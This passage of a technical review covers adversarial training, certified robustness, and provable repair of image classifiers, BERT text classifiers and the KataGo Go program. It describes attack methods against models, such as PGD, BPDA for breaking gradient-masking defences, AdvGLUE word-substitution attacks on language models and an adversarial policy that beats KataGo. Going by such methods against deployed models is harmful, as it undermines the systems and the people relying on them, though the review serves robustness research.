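minimise over θ the average, over training images, of max over x′ in S of L(θ, x′).

PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training with PGD minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

Even the image that exactly maximises the loss might not be the most useful one to train on. If there are ten classes, the network might give the correct class a probability of 0.19 on one altered image and each of the others 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is then 1.66, but the label is still right. On a second altered image, the correct class gets 0.4 and one wrong class gets 0.6, so the loss is 0.92 and the label is wrong. An attack that maximises the loss selects the first image, although only the second is a counterexample.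 *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting the attack and the training step optimise different quantities.

### Danskin's theorem

The third step updates the weights while holding the altered image fixed. After the update, a different image in the perturbation set may have the highest loss, so it isn't obvious that the worst-case loss has gone down. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that Danskin published in 1967.

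Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one training image. Danskin's theorem gives the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

rate of change of φ = max over the worst inputs x* of h · ∇L(θ, x*).

If there is only one worst input, the worst-case loss φ has the same gradient as the loss on that input. A small enough step against this gradient lowers φ, unless the gradient is zero. If several inputs tie for worst, a step lowers φ only if it lowers the loss on all of them.

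Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that the gradient at any one worst input gives a direction in which φ falls. Latorre and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. A problem with two weights and only two altered images is enough to see why. Let the losses on the two images be θ₁ + 2θ₂ and θ₁ − 2θ₂, so that

φ(θ) = max(θ₁ + 2θ₂, θ₁ − 2θ₂).

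At θ = (1, 0) both losses equal 1. If the attack returns the first image, whose gradient is (1, 2), a step of size η against this gradient moves the weights to (1 − η, −2η). The first loss falls to 1 − 5η, but the second rises to 1 + 3η, so the worst-case loss increases however small η is.

Moving the weights along the gradient instead also raises φ, to 1 + 5η. Both directions can lead up because the tie creates a crease, like the floor of a V-shaped valley, whereas on a smooth surface, if one direction led up, the opposite would lead down. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 0), which points along the valley floor, and a step against it lowers both losses to 1 − η.

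Even if exact ties are rare, near-ties cause the same problem when the step size is fixed. At θ = (1, t), with t slightly above zero, the first image is the only worst input. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds for small enough steps, but a step of size η raises the worst-case loss whenever t is below 0.75η.

In this example, however, the next step reverses the damage. After the bad step, the second image has the higher loss, and its gradient is (1, −2). Another step of size η takes the weights to (1 − 2η, 0), where both losses are 1 − 2η. Two averaged steps would have reached the same point. The example shows that training can still make progress after a step in the wrong direction, but it doesn't guarantee that a real network will recover, because its worst-case loss is much more complicated.

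The theorem also requires a true maximum, which PGD may not find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore "does not strictly apply" to adversarial training. In an example from *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the gradient is zero at an input that falls short of the maximum, so training stops although the worst-case loss could still fall. For such cases, Mądry and colleagues argued more modestly that if the attack finds a genuine adversarial example, the training step lowers the loss on that example. Their argument covers the repair set but leaves open what happens to the rest of the perturbation set.

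Latorre and colleagues built a method on the correct reading of the theorem. It runs the attack several times and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, looks for the best weighted combination of the resulting gradients. On CIFAR-10, training was more stable than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. But PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation (a layer that rescales values using the statistics of the current batch), which is a very common design. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this result. The flaw in the justification is real, but nobody has shown that it does much harm in practice.

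### One-step training and its collapse

The obvious way to make adversarial training cheaper is to use a weaker attack. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step to the edge of the box:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

If the loss were linear in the pixels, the FGSM perturbation would be the exact worst case, because it moves every pixel as far as allowed in the direction that increases the loss. Training with FGSM takes two gradient computations per update instead of eleven.

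Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, showed that training with FGSM can work if the attack starts from a random point in the box. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists a robust accuracy of 43.21% at 8/255 for their CIFAR-10 network and 44.04% for the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% for ten-step PGD training on the same design as Wong and colleagues' network. In this rough comparison, using one step instead of ten lowers robust accuracy by less than four points.

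But the method sometimes fails completely, leaving the network robust to the attack it trained on and little else. Wong and colleagues called this *catastrophic overfitting*. They saw accuracy against PGD drop to about zero within a short stretch of training, while accuracy against FGSM, the training attack, stayed high.

A single pixel is enough to illustrate this. Let t be its change as a share of ε, from −1 to 1, and suppose the best wrong score minus the right one is

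−1 + 8t(1 − t).

At t = 0 the value is −1, so the unaltered image gets the right label. The slope there is positive, so FGSM moves the pixel all the way to t = 1, where the value is −1 again and the attack fails. At t = 0.5 the value is +1 and the label is wrong. PGD with steps of 0.25 would have stopped there. A network with this curve has a low loss on every image that FGSM produces, so training on those images does little to change the curve.

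In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measured how close the loss is to linear within the box. Their measure, *gradient alignment*, is the average cosine similarity between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear. In the one-pixel example, the slope keeps its initial sign for three quarters of the range and has the opposite sign for the rest, so the alignment is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. In their networks, the alignment fell close to zero when training collapsed.

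Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss on the FGSM image + λ · (1 − gradient alignment).

The penalty keeps the loss nearly linear, which FGSM needs to be a good attack. Computing it requires differentiating a gradient, which uses up part of the time FGSM saves. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty has a robust accuracy of 43.93% on RobustBench. As a simpler safeguard, Wong and colleagues periodically ran PGD on some training images and stopped training when accuracy under the attack dropped.

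A random start seems only to delay the collapse until the perturbations are larger. *Time-Efficient Evaluation* shows the same pattern on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 for N-FGSM, a later one-step method with stronger noise. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. N-AAER is N-FGSM with a penalty on images where the attack's step lowers the loss instead of raising it.

| ε | N-FGSM | N-AAER | Ten-step PGD |
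|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 22.68 | 22.93 | 23.78 |
| 12/255 | 14.57 | 14.73 | 15.61 |
| 16/255 | 10.30 | 10.35 | 10.93 |
| 32/255 | 0.00 | 3.46 | 4.13 |

For perturbations up to 16/255, N-FGSM stays within about a point of PGD training in robust accuracy and uses a fraction of the compute. At 32/255 it provides no robustness, and the first three rows show no sign of this failure.

TAPS could rely on a single attack step because certified training keeps the loss smooth, which plain adversarial training does not ensure. The error in a single-step estimate of the worst-case loss depends on the weights, so minimizing the estimate can lead to weights for which it is far too low. Checking with a stronger attack during training detects this and takes little compute.

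### Robust overfitting

Training too long against a strong attack can make a network less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described this problem in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, where they tracked *robust error*, the share of images that the network misclassifies under attack. Robust error on test images reached its lowest point shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then rose for the rest of training while robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this *robust overfitting*. Ordinary training of large networks usually causes much less overfitting, and engineers were used to training for as long as they could.

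Unlike in catastrophic overfitting, the network here withstands PGD on its training images. Its failures on held-out images come from the same attack.

The remedy was to stop training when robust error was lowest on held-out images. A network trained this way reaches 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, compared with 53.08% for TRADES, an influential 2019 method with a redesigned loss. The comparison isn't exact, because the TRADES network is narrower and was trained for a slightly smaller ε, but it suggests that early stopping could have produced part of the improvement credited to new loss functions.

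Adding training data helps much more. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and researchers now add millions of artificial ones from image generators. The decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, which has two entries on the leaderboard, reaches 57.09% without artificial images and 67.73% with 20 million of them and a slightly shallower network. Each of the top ten entries uses between 20 and 300 million artificial images.

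### A repair tuned to one attack

A network can also pass tests on new photographs but fail against a new attack. Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) tested this unusually directly in *DeepProv* by repairing the same networks several times, each time for a different attack, and then trying all the attacks on each version.

DeepProv changes the outputs of individual units while the network runs, without changing the weights. It first records how active each unit is on ordinary images and on attacked ones. It then switches off units that are active only under attack. For other units that behave differently under attack, it moves the output towards a typical value from ordinary images, and the setting that worked best replaces the output with that value. DeepProv keeps a change only if it gains more accuracy under attack than it loses on unaltered images.

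The table shows some of the results for a small MNIST network, as percentage accuracy. APGD-DLR is one of Croce and Hein's improved versions of PGD. SPSA and Square are attacks that don't need the network's gradients.

| Repaired for | Tested on PGD | Tested on SPSA | Tested on APGD-DLR | Tested on Square | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.50 | 4.14 | 40.56 | 38.43 | 97.70 |
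| PGD | 74.56 | 79.65 | 49.55 | 39.33 | 97.03 |
| SPSA | 72.45 | 87.54 | 25.21 | 27.56 | 95.89 |
| APGD-DLR | 6.19 | 9.74 | 62.84 | 56.74 | 97.50 |
| Square | 5.90 | 10.45 | 61.68 | 58.30 | 97.57 |

The attacks fall into two pairs. A repair for PGD also works against SPSA, and a repair for APGD-DLR also works against Square. Repairs transfer little between the pairs, and the SPSA repair makes the network worse against APGD-DLR and Square. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the overall pattern as partial transfer, which is fair on average but leaves out this split. Testing the PGD repair only on SPSA would have suggested that it generalised very well.

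The first row is a reason to be cautious about all the others. An image on which PGD succeeds is not robust, so if the attacks had the same ε, the unrepaired network's robust accuracy is at most 3.5%. APGD-DLR left 40.56% of the images correctly classified, so it would then have missed counterexamples for at least 37% of the images. The same reasoning applies to the repaired networks, so the informative figure for the PGD repair is 39.33%, the lowest in its row, and an attack designed around the repair might well reduce it further.

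On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the repairs had less effect. Ben Hmida and colleagues attribute this to the network's many weights and varied unit outputs, which make it harder to choose the typical values. They therefore added a detector to flag inputs that look attacked, and applied the repair only to those. Accuracy against PGD then rose from 3.14% to 63.29%. But a real attacker could also try to evade the detector, which the standard attacks in the tests were not designed to do.

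Robustness to one type of perturbation also carries over poorly to others. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* notes that adversarial training works well in practice "at least when evaluated against" the kind of change used in training. Certified networks have the same limitation. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents a CIFAR-10 network with certificates for changes of limited total length. The network correctly classifies 81.6% of unaltered images, 68.8% under attacks that may change every colour value by up to 2/255, and only 21.0% when the limit is 8/255.

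### Broken defences and standard tests

Many early defences failed against well-designed attacks. The best-known study of this problem, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), examined nine defences from papers accepted at a single conference. Seven of them worked mainly by making gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding steps that have no gradient or by randomising the input. Attacks adapted to these seven defences broke six completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was also among the nine, and it held up.

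"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), an attack technique still in regular use. If part of a defence has no useful gradient, the attacker runs that part as normal to compute the output, but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences. One of them, k-winners-take-all, which uses erratic units, now has a robust accuracy of 7.40% on RobustBench, and the leaderboard cites an adapted attack that reduced a related network's accuracy to 0.16%. Four other defences near the bottom of the leaderboard have between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than a network with no defence.

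These episodes are mostly in the past, because they changed how researchers test. Croce and Hein released their combination of four attacks as a package called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the user. RobustBench runs it on every entry, and the leaderboard's robust accuracies given above come from it unless a stronger attack exists. With a standard package, researchers are no longer tempted to test their own defences with weak attacks. Tests still vary slightly; for instance, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the four attacks and tests a quarter of the images, which gives figures about half a point higher than the leaderboard's.

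Testing against a fixed set of attacks encourages defences that defeat only those attacks. RobustBench therefore excludes defences that use randomness or run their own optimisation while classifying, because these features tend to obstruct gradients without removing counterexamples. It also invites outsiders to submit attacks adapted to particular defences, and publishes the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained alongside the accuracy under AutoAttack.

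The two columns sometimes rank networks differently. MeanSparse is an add-on for trained networks that suppresses small variations in their internal values. Added to the leaderboard's best network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack with BPDA reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without the add-on. On another network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy fell to 68.94% under BPDA. In both cases, AutoAttack overestimated accuracy with the add-on by more than the apparent gain. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks networks by AutoAttack alone and so names MeanSparse as the most robust.

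### The gap between tested and proved accuracy

The highest robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is 73.71%, for a network that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. SortNet has the best deterministic certified accuracy at the same ε, 40.39%, and classifies 54.84% of unaltered images correctly. The two robustness figures belong to different networks, and several things contribute to the 33-point difference between them, so it does not measure the share of images on which the first network has undetected vulnerabilities.

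*Missed counterexamples* account for some of it. The 73.71% is an upper bound, and it is hard to say how far a better attack could lower it. The figures for most entries near the top of the leaderboard have not changed since AutoAttack tested them, and the others fell by 0.4 to 7 points. This suggests that the true figure isn't drastically lower, though it proves nothing about any single image.

Loose bounds also contribute, since a verifier may fail to certify an image that is in fact robust. How much this matters depends almost entirely on how the network was trained. Melis and colleagues compared their adversarially trained teacher at 8/255 with its certified student, which has the same seven-layer design.

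| Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (adversarial training) | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| Student (AD-CERT) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the student, the verifier and the attacks leave only 0.85% of the images undecided. For the teacher, they leave undecided almost every image that the attacks did not break, so its true robust accuracy is only proven to lie between roughly zero and 41.99%. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), which introduced SortNet, reports a small gap for that network, similar to the student's, with 41.50% accuracy under attack and 40.39% certified.

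Training the student for provability also lowered its accuracy, by 5.3 points under attack and almost 20 points on unaltered images. Some of its mistakes therefore occur without any attack.

SortNet pays this price through its design. None of its scores can change by more than the largest change to any colour value. Within a box of 8/255, the leading score can fall by at most 8/255 and a rival can rise by at most 8/255, so a lead of more than 16/255 guarantees the label. Brau and colleagues give the general form for changes of this type,

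certified ε = lead / (2L),

where the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast any score can change, and is 1 for SortNet. The certificate needs only one run of the network and no verifier. But the limit applies everywhere, including far from any photograph, where robustness is of no use to anyone, and it makes large leads hard to learn. Even so, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for certificates at this ε.

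These comparisons leave most of the 33-point gap unexplained. The teacher's 41.99% is only 1.6 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. The other 32 points separate a small adversarially trained network from a very large one trained on 300 million artificial images. So the gap is largely due to scale, and certified training has not yet benefited from scale as much. One likely obstacle for interval-based methods is that the bounds widen with every layer.

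Scaling up training may not bring robust accuracy to 100% either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the work behind the leading entry, predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% regardless of training compute. It estimates a similar limit for people, because some attacked images no longer match their labels. The specification is wrong for those images, since it treats a change of 8/255 as never altering the correct answer.

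Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, though less than certified training does. Bunzel compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The robust networks averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered images, about 12 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that difference comes from older or smaller designs. For the 41 robust networks that Bunzel could match with an ordinary network of exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 points.

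## Repairing text classifiers with a guarantee on the listed failures

DeepProv's repairs of image classifiers came with test results but no guarantee. Other repair methods offer guarantees for the failures in the repair set. A *pointwise* guarantee covers only those inputs, while a *regional* guarantee covers every input in some set around each of them, as a certificate does.

Anyone can check a pointwise guarantee by running the repaired network on the listed failures. The hard part is finding weights that pass this check without making other answers worse. A regional guarantee needs a proof, which SpecRepair gets from the verifier at the end of its loop.

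### Points, lines and linear regions

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, offer both kinds. Each weight in a ReLU network helps determine which units are on and also affects the values those units pass along, so changing a weight can change the output non-linearly. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by using two copies of the network. A frozen copy determines which units are on, and the repair changes only the other copy, which computes the values. For any given input, the output is then a linear function of the weights in any one layer, so a linear-programming solver can find the smallest change to that layer that corrects every listed input.

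The regional version works because a ReLU network divides its input space into *linear regions*. Within each region the same units are on, so the network is linear there and a linear specification only needs checking at the corners, as with Boetius and colleagues' linear models. Repairing a region therefore means repairing a finite list of points, and the frozen copy keeps the corners from moving during the repair.

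Finding all the linear regions is fast only for lines and planes through the input space. Sotoudeh and Thakur give the example of a digit classifier whose accuracy falls from 96.5% to 20% on images with artificial fog. Their method can repair the classifier along the whole line from a clean image to its foggy version, which covers every amount of fog in between but not images just off the line.

Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, also give a regional guarantee for ReLU networks. Their method, REASSURE, leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small patch network for the linear region that contains the failure. The patch corrects the output throughout this region and fades to zero just outside it. The region's edges lie where the network's units switch on or off, not where an engineer chooses, so the region may be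 much smaller than the perturbation set that matters in practice.

Both methods add parts to the network. Tao, Nawas and colleagues present a method that keeps the original structure in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2023).

### How WARP repairs a text classifier

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, applied pointwise repair to BERT and DistilBERT, two small language models that turn a text into a list of numbers for a classifier to label. Each classifier decided either whether a review is positive or negative (sentiment) or whether one text follows from another (entailment). The failures came from AdvGLUE, a public collection of texts altered by several attack methods in ways meant to preserve the meaning, such as replacing a word with a synonym. The repair sets held just over 100 failures for each sentiment classifier and about 50 for each entailment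 classifier.

WARP changes only the second-to-last layer, which has 768 × 768 weights. According to Hsu and colleagues, earlier provable repairs of such models changed only the last layer, which has 2 × 768 weights when there are two classes. WARP keeps everything before the second-to-last layer fixed, so the repair doesn't change the vector v of 768 numbers that this layer receives for a given text.

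The *gap* is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one, so it is positive when the label is right. Leaving out a constant, it equals

gap(W) = (w_right − w_wrong) · σ(Wv + b),

where W and b are the weights and offsets of the repaired layer, and w_right and w_wrong are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The function σ is a ReLU in DistilBERT and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve, in BERT. Because of σ, the gap is not linear in W. WARP therefore estimates the effect of a small change ΔW from the slope σ′ at the current weights:

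gap(W + ΔW) ≈ gap(W) + (w_right − w_wrong) · [σ′(Wv + b) ⊙ ΔWv],

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

With this estimate, each round of the repair solves the problem

minimise (ρ/2)‖ΔW‖² + λ Σ ξᵢ, subject to

- estimated gap ≥ 1.0 − ξᵢ for every listed failure, with ξᵢ ≥ 0
- estimated gap ≥ 0.3 for every preserved text.

The preserved texts are 800 sentiment texts or 200 entailment texts that the classifier already labels correctly. Each ξᵢ lets a failure fall short of the required gap, so a round can make partial progress. The constants ρ and λ set the penalties for changing the weights and for falling short. The problem is a convex quadratic program (a quadratic objective with linear constraints), which standard solvers handle efficiently. To keep the program small, WARP lets the repaired layer's output, before σ, move in only two directions per round.

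One round may not be enough, because the estimate ignores units that switch on along the way. Suppose that moving the weights a distance u in some direction gives one text the gap

−1 + 2u − ReLU(u − 0.5).

At u = 0 the last unit is off, so the estimated gap is −1 + 2u and the solver picks u = 1 to reach a gap of 1. The true gap there is only 0.5. WARP then recomputes the slope at u = 1, where it is 1 instead of 2, and moves to u = 1.5, where the true gap is 1.

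After each round, WARP runs the actual network on all the listed failures and stops only if every true gap is at least 1.0. The four repairs that Hsu and colleagues report took four to six rounds.

### One exact guarantee and one approximate one

The guarantee on the listed failures is exact because the stopping test runs the final network on every listed text and confirms that it classifies each one correctly, however poor the linear estimates were. The guarantee is therefore not specific to WARP. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network also fixed every listed failure in all four settings, and the same test would confirm it. The quadratic program is one way to find suitable weights, and it can fail. When Hsu and colleagues allowed only one direction of movement per round, the program for BERT on entailment had no solution.

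The stopping test does not check the preserved texts, so their guarantee rests on the linear estimate. On sentiment, 798 of 800 preserved texts met the required gap of 0.3 with DistilBERT and 786 of 800 with BERT. On entailment, all 200 met it with both models. The 16 texts that fell short still had the right label. Adding the preserved texts to the stopping test would make their guarantee exact too, but the repair would then need some extra rounds or occasionally fail to finish.

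### Results on unseen attacked texts

Hsu and colleagues tested the repaired classifiers on attacked texts from a separate part of AdvGLUE, 1,207 for sentiment and 222 for entailment. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the attack methods for attacked texts. WARP and full fine-tuning both fixed all the listed failures in every row.

| Task and model | Attacked, original | Attacked, full fine-tuning | Attacked, WARP | Clean, original | Clean, full fine-tuning | Clean, WARP |
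|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, DistilBERT | 22.3 | 50.2 | 69.0 | 98.2 | 93.6 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, BERT | 23.2 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| Entailment, DistilBERT | 37.4 | 36.3 | 44.1 | 99.2 | 80.8 | 83.8 |
| Entailment, BERT | 39.3 | 40.1 | 47.9 | 99.0 | 87.4 | 86.2 |

WARP did better than full fine-tuning on unseen attacked texts in all four settings, so fixing the whole list is weak evidence of how well a repair generalises. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to WARP's tight limits on how the weights may change, since full fine-tuning can adjust tens of millions of weights to fit fewer than 1,000 texts. They also tried LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the same layer by gradient descent. It fixed only 45.5% to 91.9% of the listed failures and did worse than WARP on attacked texts, but it kept clean accuracy at 97% or more.

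The gains on entailment are small. The repaired classifiers remain below the 50% expected from random guessing, and with 222 texts the margin of error is more than 6 points either way. For BERT, 3.5 of the 8.6 points gained came from a short round of fine-tuning before the repair, which makes the gap more sensitive to the weights.

The test uses held-out texts altered by the same six attack methods that produced the repair set. All the altered texts already existed, and nobody reran the attacks on the repaired classifiers.

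The clean figures measure only how many correct labels the repair preserved, because Hsu and colleagues chose the clean test texts from those the classifier labelled correctly just beforehand. Accuracy on these texts therefore started at 100%. For DistilBERT on sentiment, the repair fixed 108 listed failures but made the classifier mislabel about 172 of the 2,000 clean texts. The clean texts for entailment came from that task's training data, so they may be easier to classify than new texts.

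### A possible shortcut

The results on sentiment may also overstate how much robustness the repair added. The original classifiers were right on less than a quarter of the attacked texts. Since there are two labels, reversing every one of their answers would make them right on more than three quarters.

Hsu and colleagues' experiments with different numbers of preserved texts suggest that the repair can exploit this. The table shows DistilBERT's results on sentiment.

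| Preserved texts | Accuracy on attacked texts | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.5% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| 200 | 72.0% | 79.8% |
| 800 | 69.0% | 91.4% |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 95.8% |

With no preserved texts, the repaired classifier reversed almost all its answers on clean texts. Just before the repair, it classified 20.9% of attacked texts correctly, so reversing every answer on those texts would have given 79.1% accuracy, almost exactly what was measured after the repair.

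Preserved texts prevent this on clean texts like themselves. But the preserved and clean sentiment texts are customer reviews from Yelp, whereas the attacked ones are altered sentences from film reviews. A repaired classifier could keep its answers on Yelp reviews and reverse many of its answers on film reviews, which would score well in both columns without making it more robust. A test on unaltered film reviews could rule this out, but Hsu and colleagues do not report one. The same doubt applies to full fine-tuning, which used the same preserved texts.

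### A radius around an internal vector

WARP also gives each repaired text a certified radius. As with SortNet's certificates, it equals the gap divided by 2L, but the Lipschitz constant is now

L = ‖W‖ · ‖W_c‖.

Here W_c is the last layer's weight matrix, and each norm is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector.

The certificate covers changes to v of up to this radius, but it does not bound how far replacing a word moves v, which depends on all the earlier layers. An engineer could run those layers on an altered text to measure the change in v, but running the whole network would give the label directly. To protect against an attacker who replaces words, the proof would have to cover every allowed replacement.

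The certified radii are too small to cover the attacked texts in the test set. For DistilBERT on sentiment, only 5 of the 1,207 attacked texts were within 20 times the certified radius of a repaired text. For BERT, none were within 90 times the radius on entailment or 150 times on sentiment.

Distance did matter in DistilBERT's sentiment results. The repaired classifier was right on 88% of the attacked texts between 20 and 25 radii from the nearest repaired text, but only 47% of those more than 50 radii away. The repair seems to have generalised mainly to texts that the model represents similarly to the repaired ones.

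To test how conservative the certificates are, Hsu and colleagues added random changes to v and increased their size until the label flipped. The median size at the first flip was 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They conclude that the true robustness is much greater than the guarantee.

This conclusion is too strong, because random changes are a poor way to find the nearest flip. In 768 dimensions, even the best of 1,000 random changes typically has only about 12% of its length in the most harmful direction. If the gap is roughly linear around v and the first flip appears at 25 radii, an attacker who knew that direction could flip the label at about 3 radii. For BERT, the same calculation gives roughly 30 to 50 radii. A gradient-based search, such as PGD, would have been a better test.

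### PROF: a guarantee over each listed person's alternatives

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give a regional guarantee for a different specification. Their networks predict outcomes such as income or credit risk from personal data. The specification requires the prediction to stay the same when only protected attributes such as gender, race or age change. Their method, PROF, guarantees this for all alternative versions of 100 people drawn at random from the training data. When only gender varies, each person has so few versions that a computer can try them all. Other specifications also let an unprotected attribute vary slightly, such as working hours by one hour a week, and each person can then have infinitely many versions.

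PROF first computes interval bounds on the last hidden layer for each person's set, then narrows them by gradient descent, much as certified training does. This step has no guarantee. PROF then uses a mixed-integer solver, with linear bounds instead of intervals, to find the smallest change to the last layer that keeps each person's score on one side of zero throughout that person's set.

One of their examples shows the benefit. A network approves an application when

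1 − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂)

is at least zero. The protected attribute x₁ can be anything from 0 to 8, and x₂ can vary from −1 to 1. At x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 the score is 0.2, but at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1 it is −0.6, so the network violates the specification.

Interval arithmetic allows both ReLUs to equal 14 at once, so the solver would have to shrink both weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep the score from going below zero. Linear bounds show that the two ReLUs never add up to more than 19.6, so shrinking them to −0.051 is enough. (The true maximum is 16, so −0.0625 would be enough.) Both repairs are sound, but the one based on linear bounds changes the network less.

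Ma and colleagues report in their abstract "generalization" of up to 93.16% on the entire input space. This figure comes from sampling, not from a proof. They drew 100,000 random inputs in each of nine settings and counted how many had an alternative version with a different prediction. The average share of such inputs fell from 4.79% before the repair to 0.33% after it, a relative reduction of about 93%. The proofs cover only the 100 people in each setting.

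Ma and colleagues also ran new searches on the repaired networks with four published tools, none of them designed to target PROF. On average, the tools found 84% to 95% fewer violations than on the original networks. The worst result was for a network that predicts income, with race as the protected attribute, where one tool still found 74% as many violations as before the repair. The violation rate in random samples had also fallen only modestly for that network, from 0.53% to 0.30%.

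Fairness figures like these need to be read alongside accuracy, since a network that gives everyone the same answer satisfies the specification. PROF lowered accuracy by 2.27 points on average. On the German credit data, no sampled input violated the specification after repair, and accuracy was 69.67%. The repaired networks may have come close to approving everyone, which would be about as accurate because about 70% of the applicants in that dataset are rated good risks.

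### How often repairs harm other behaviour

Papers that introduce a repair method usually test it on networks and data their authors chose. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods under the same conditions on five image classifiers. The study kept the images used for repair separate from the test images and measured how many of the original network's test errors each repair corrected.

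Methods corrected more than 5% of the held-out test errors without lowering overall accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. Ten of these used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network. Three methods never lowered accuracy on any classifier they could run on, but one of them corrected no errors on four of the five classifiers.

Methods that corrected more errors usually introduced more new ones. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections are easier to make, corrected 36.49% of errors on average, but made the network misclassify 12.39% of the test images it had previously classified correctly. Robustness improved in some cases and declined in others. HUDD, which retrains on representative failures, gave some of the best accuracy gains but made every classifier easier to attack.

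REASSURE, one of the 16 methods, needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers, so You and colleagues could not apply it to several of the classifiers. On MNIST, an attack succeeded on 89.2% of test images after the repair, about a tenth more than before. This does not contradict Fu and Li's guarantee, which covers only the repaired linear regions, not attacks on other images.

Repairs also became less effective on larger networks. Apricot, which adjusts weights by comparing networks trained on different parts of the data, corrected more than 70% of the errors made by an eight-layer digit classifier, but only 2.62% of the errors made by a 69-layer classifier of small photographs. It lowered the accuracy of a 249-layer ImageNet classifier by more than 10%.

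## Repairing a Go program against adversaries

Researchers repaired a program that plays the board game Go, then trained new opponents to beat the repaired version. By contrast, nobody reran the attacks on the text classifiers that WARP repaired.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of the same colour that are connected along the grid lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it (its *liberties*). Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

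KataGo is the strongest Go program whose code is public. Its neural network takes a position and returns promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then uses the network to explore how the game might continue. More search, measured in *visits* per move, makes KataGo stronger but slower. The network learned mainly from games against itself.

No human can match KataGo. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won two of three games against it, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favour, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Before the match, he said that beating AI in an even game is currently impossible, as quoted in International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

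Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of repairing such a program. They expected robustness to be easier to achieve in Go than in most settings. KataGo's ordinary play is far beyond human level, whereas image classifiers struggle to do better than people even on ordinary inputs. An attacker is limited to legal moves, at most 362 per turn including a pass. Go is also adversarial, so KataGo has always trained against an opponent trying to win. A robust Go program need not give up ordinary strength, because a perfect player would do well against every opponent.

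### The cyclic weakness

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at ten million. The adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses the game because so many stones are captured at once. A person would capture the small group inside, which gives the ring new liberties. The adversary is otherwise very weak and loses to amateurs.

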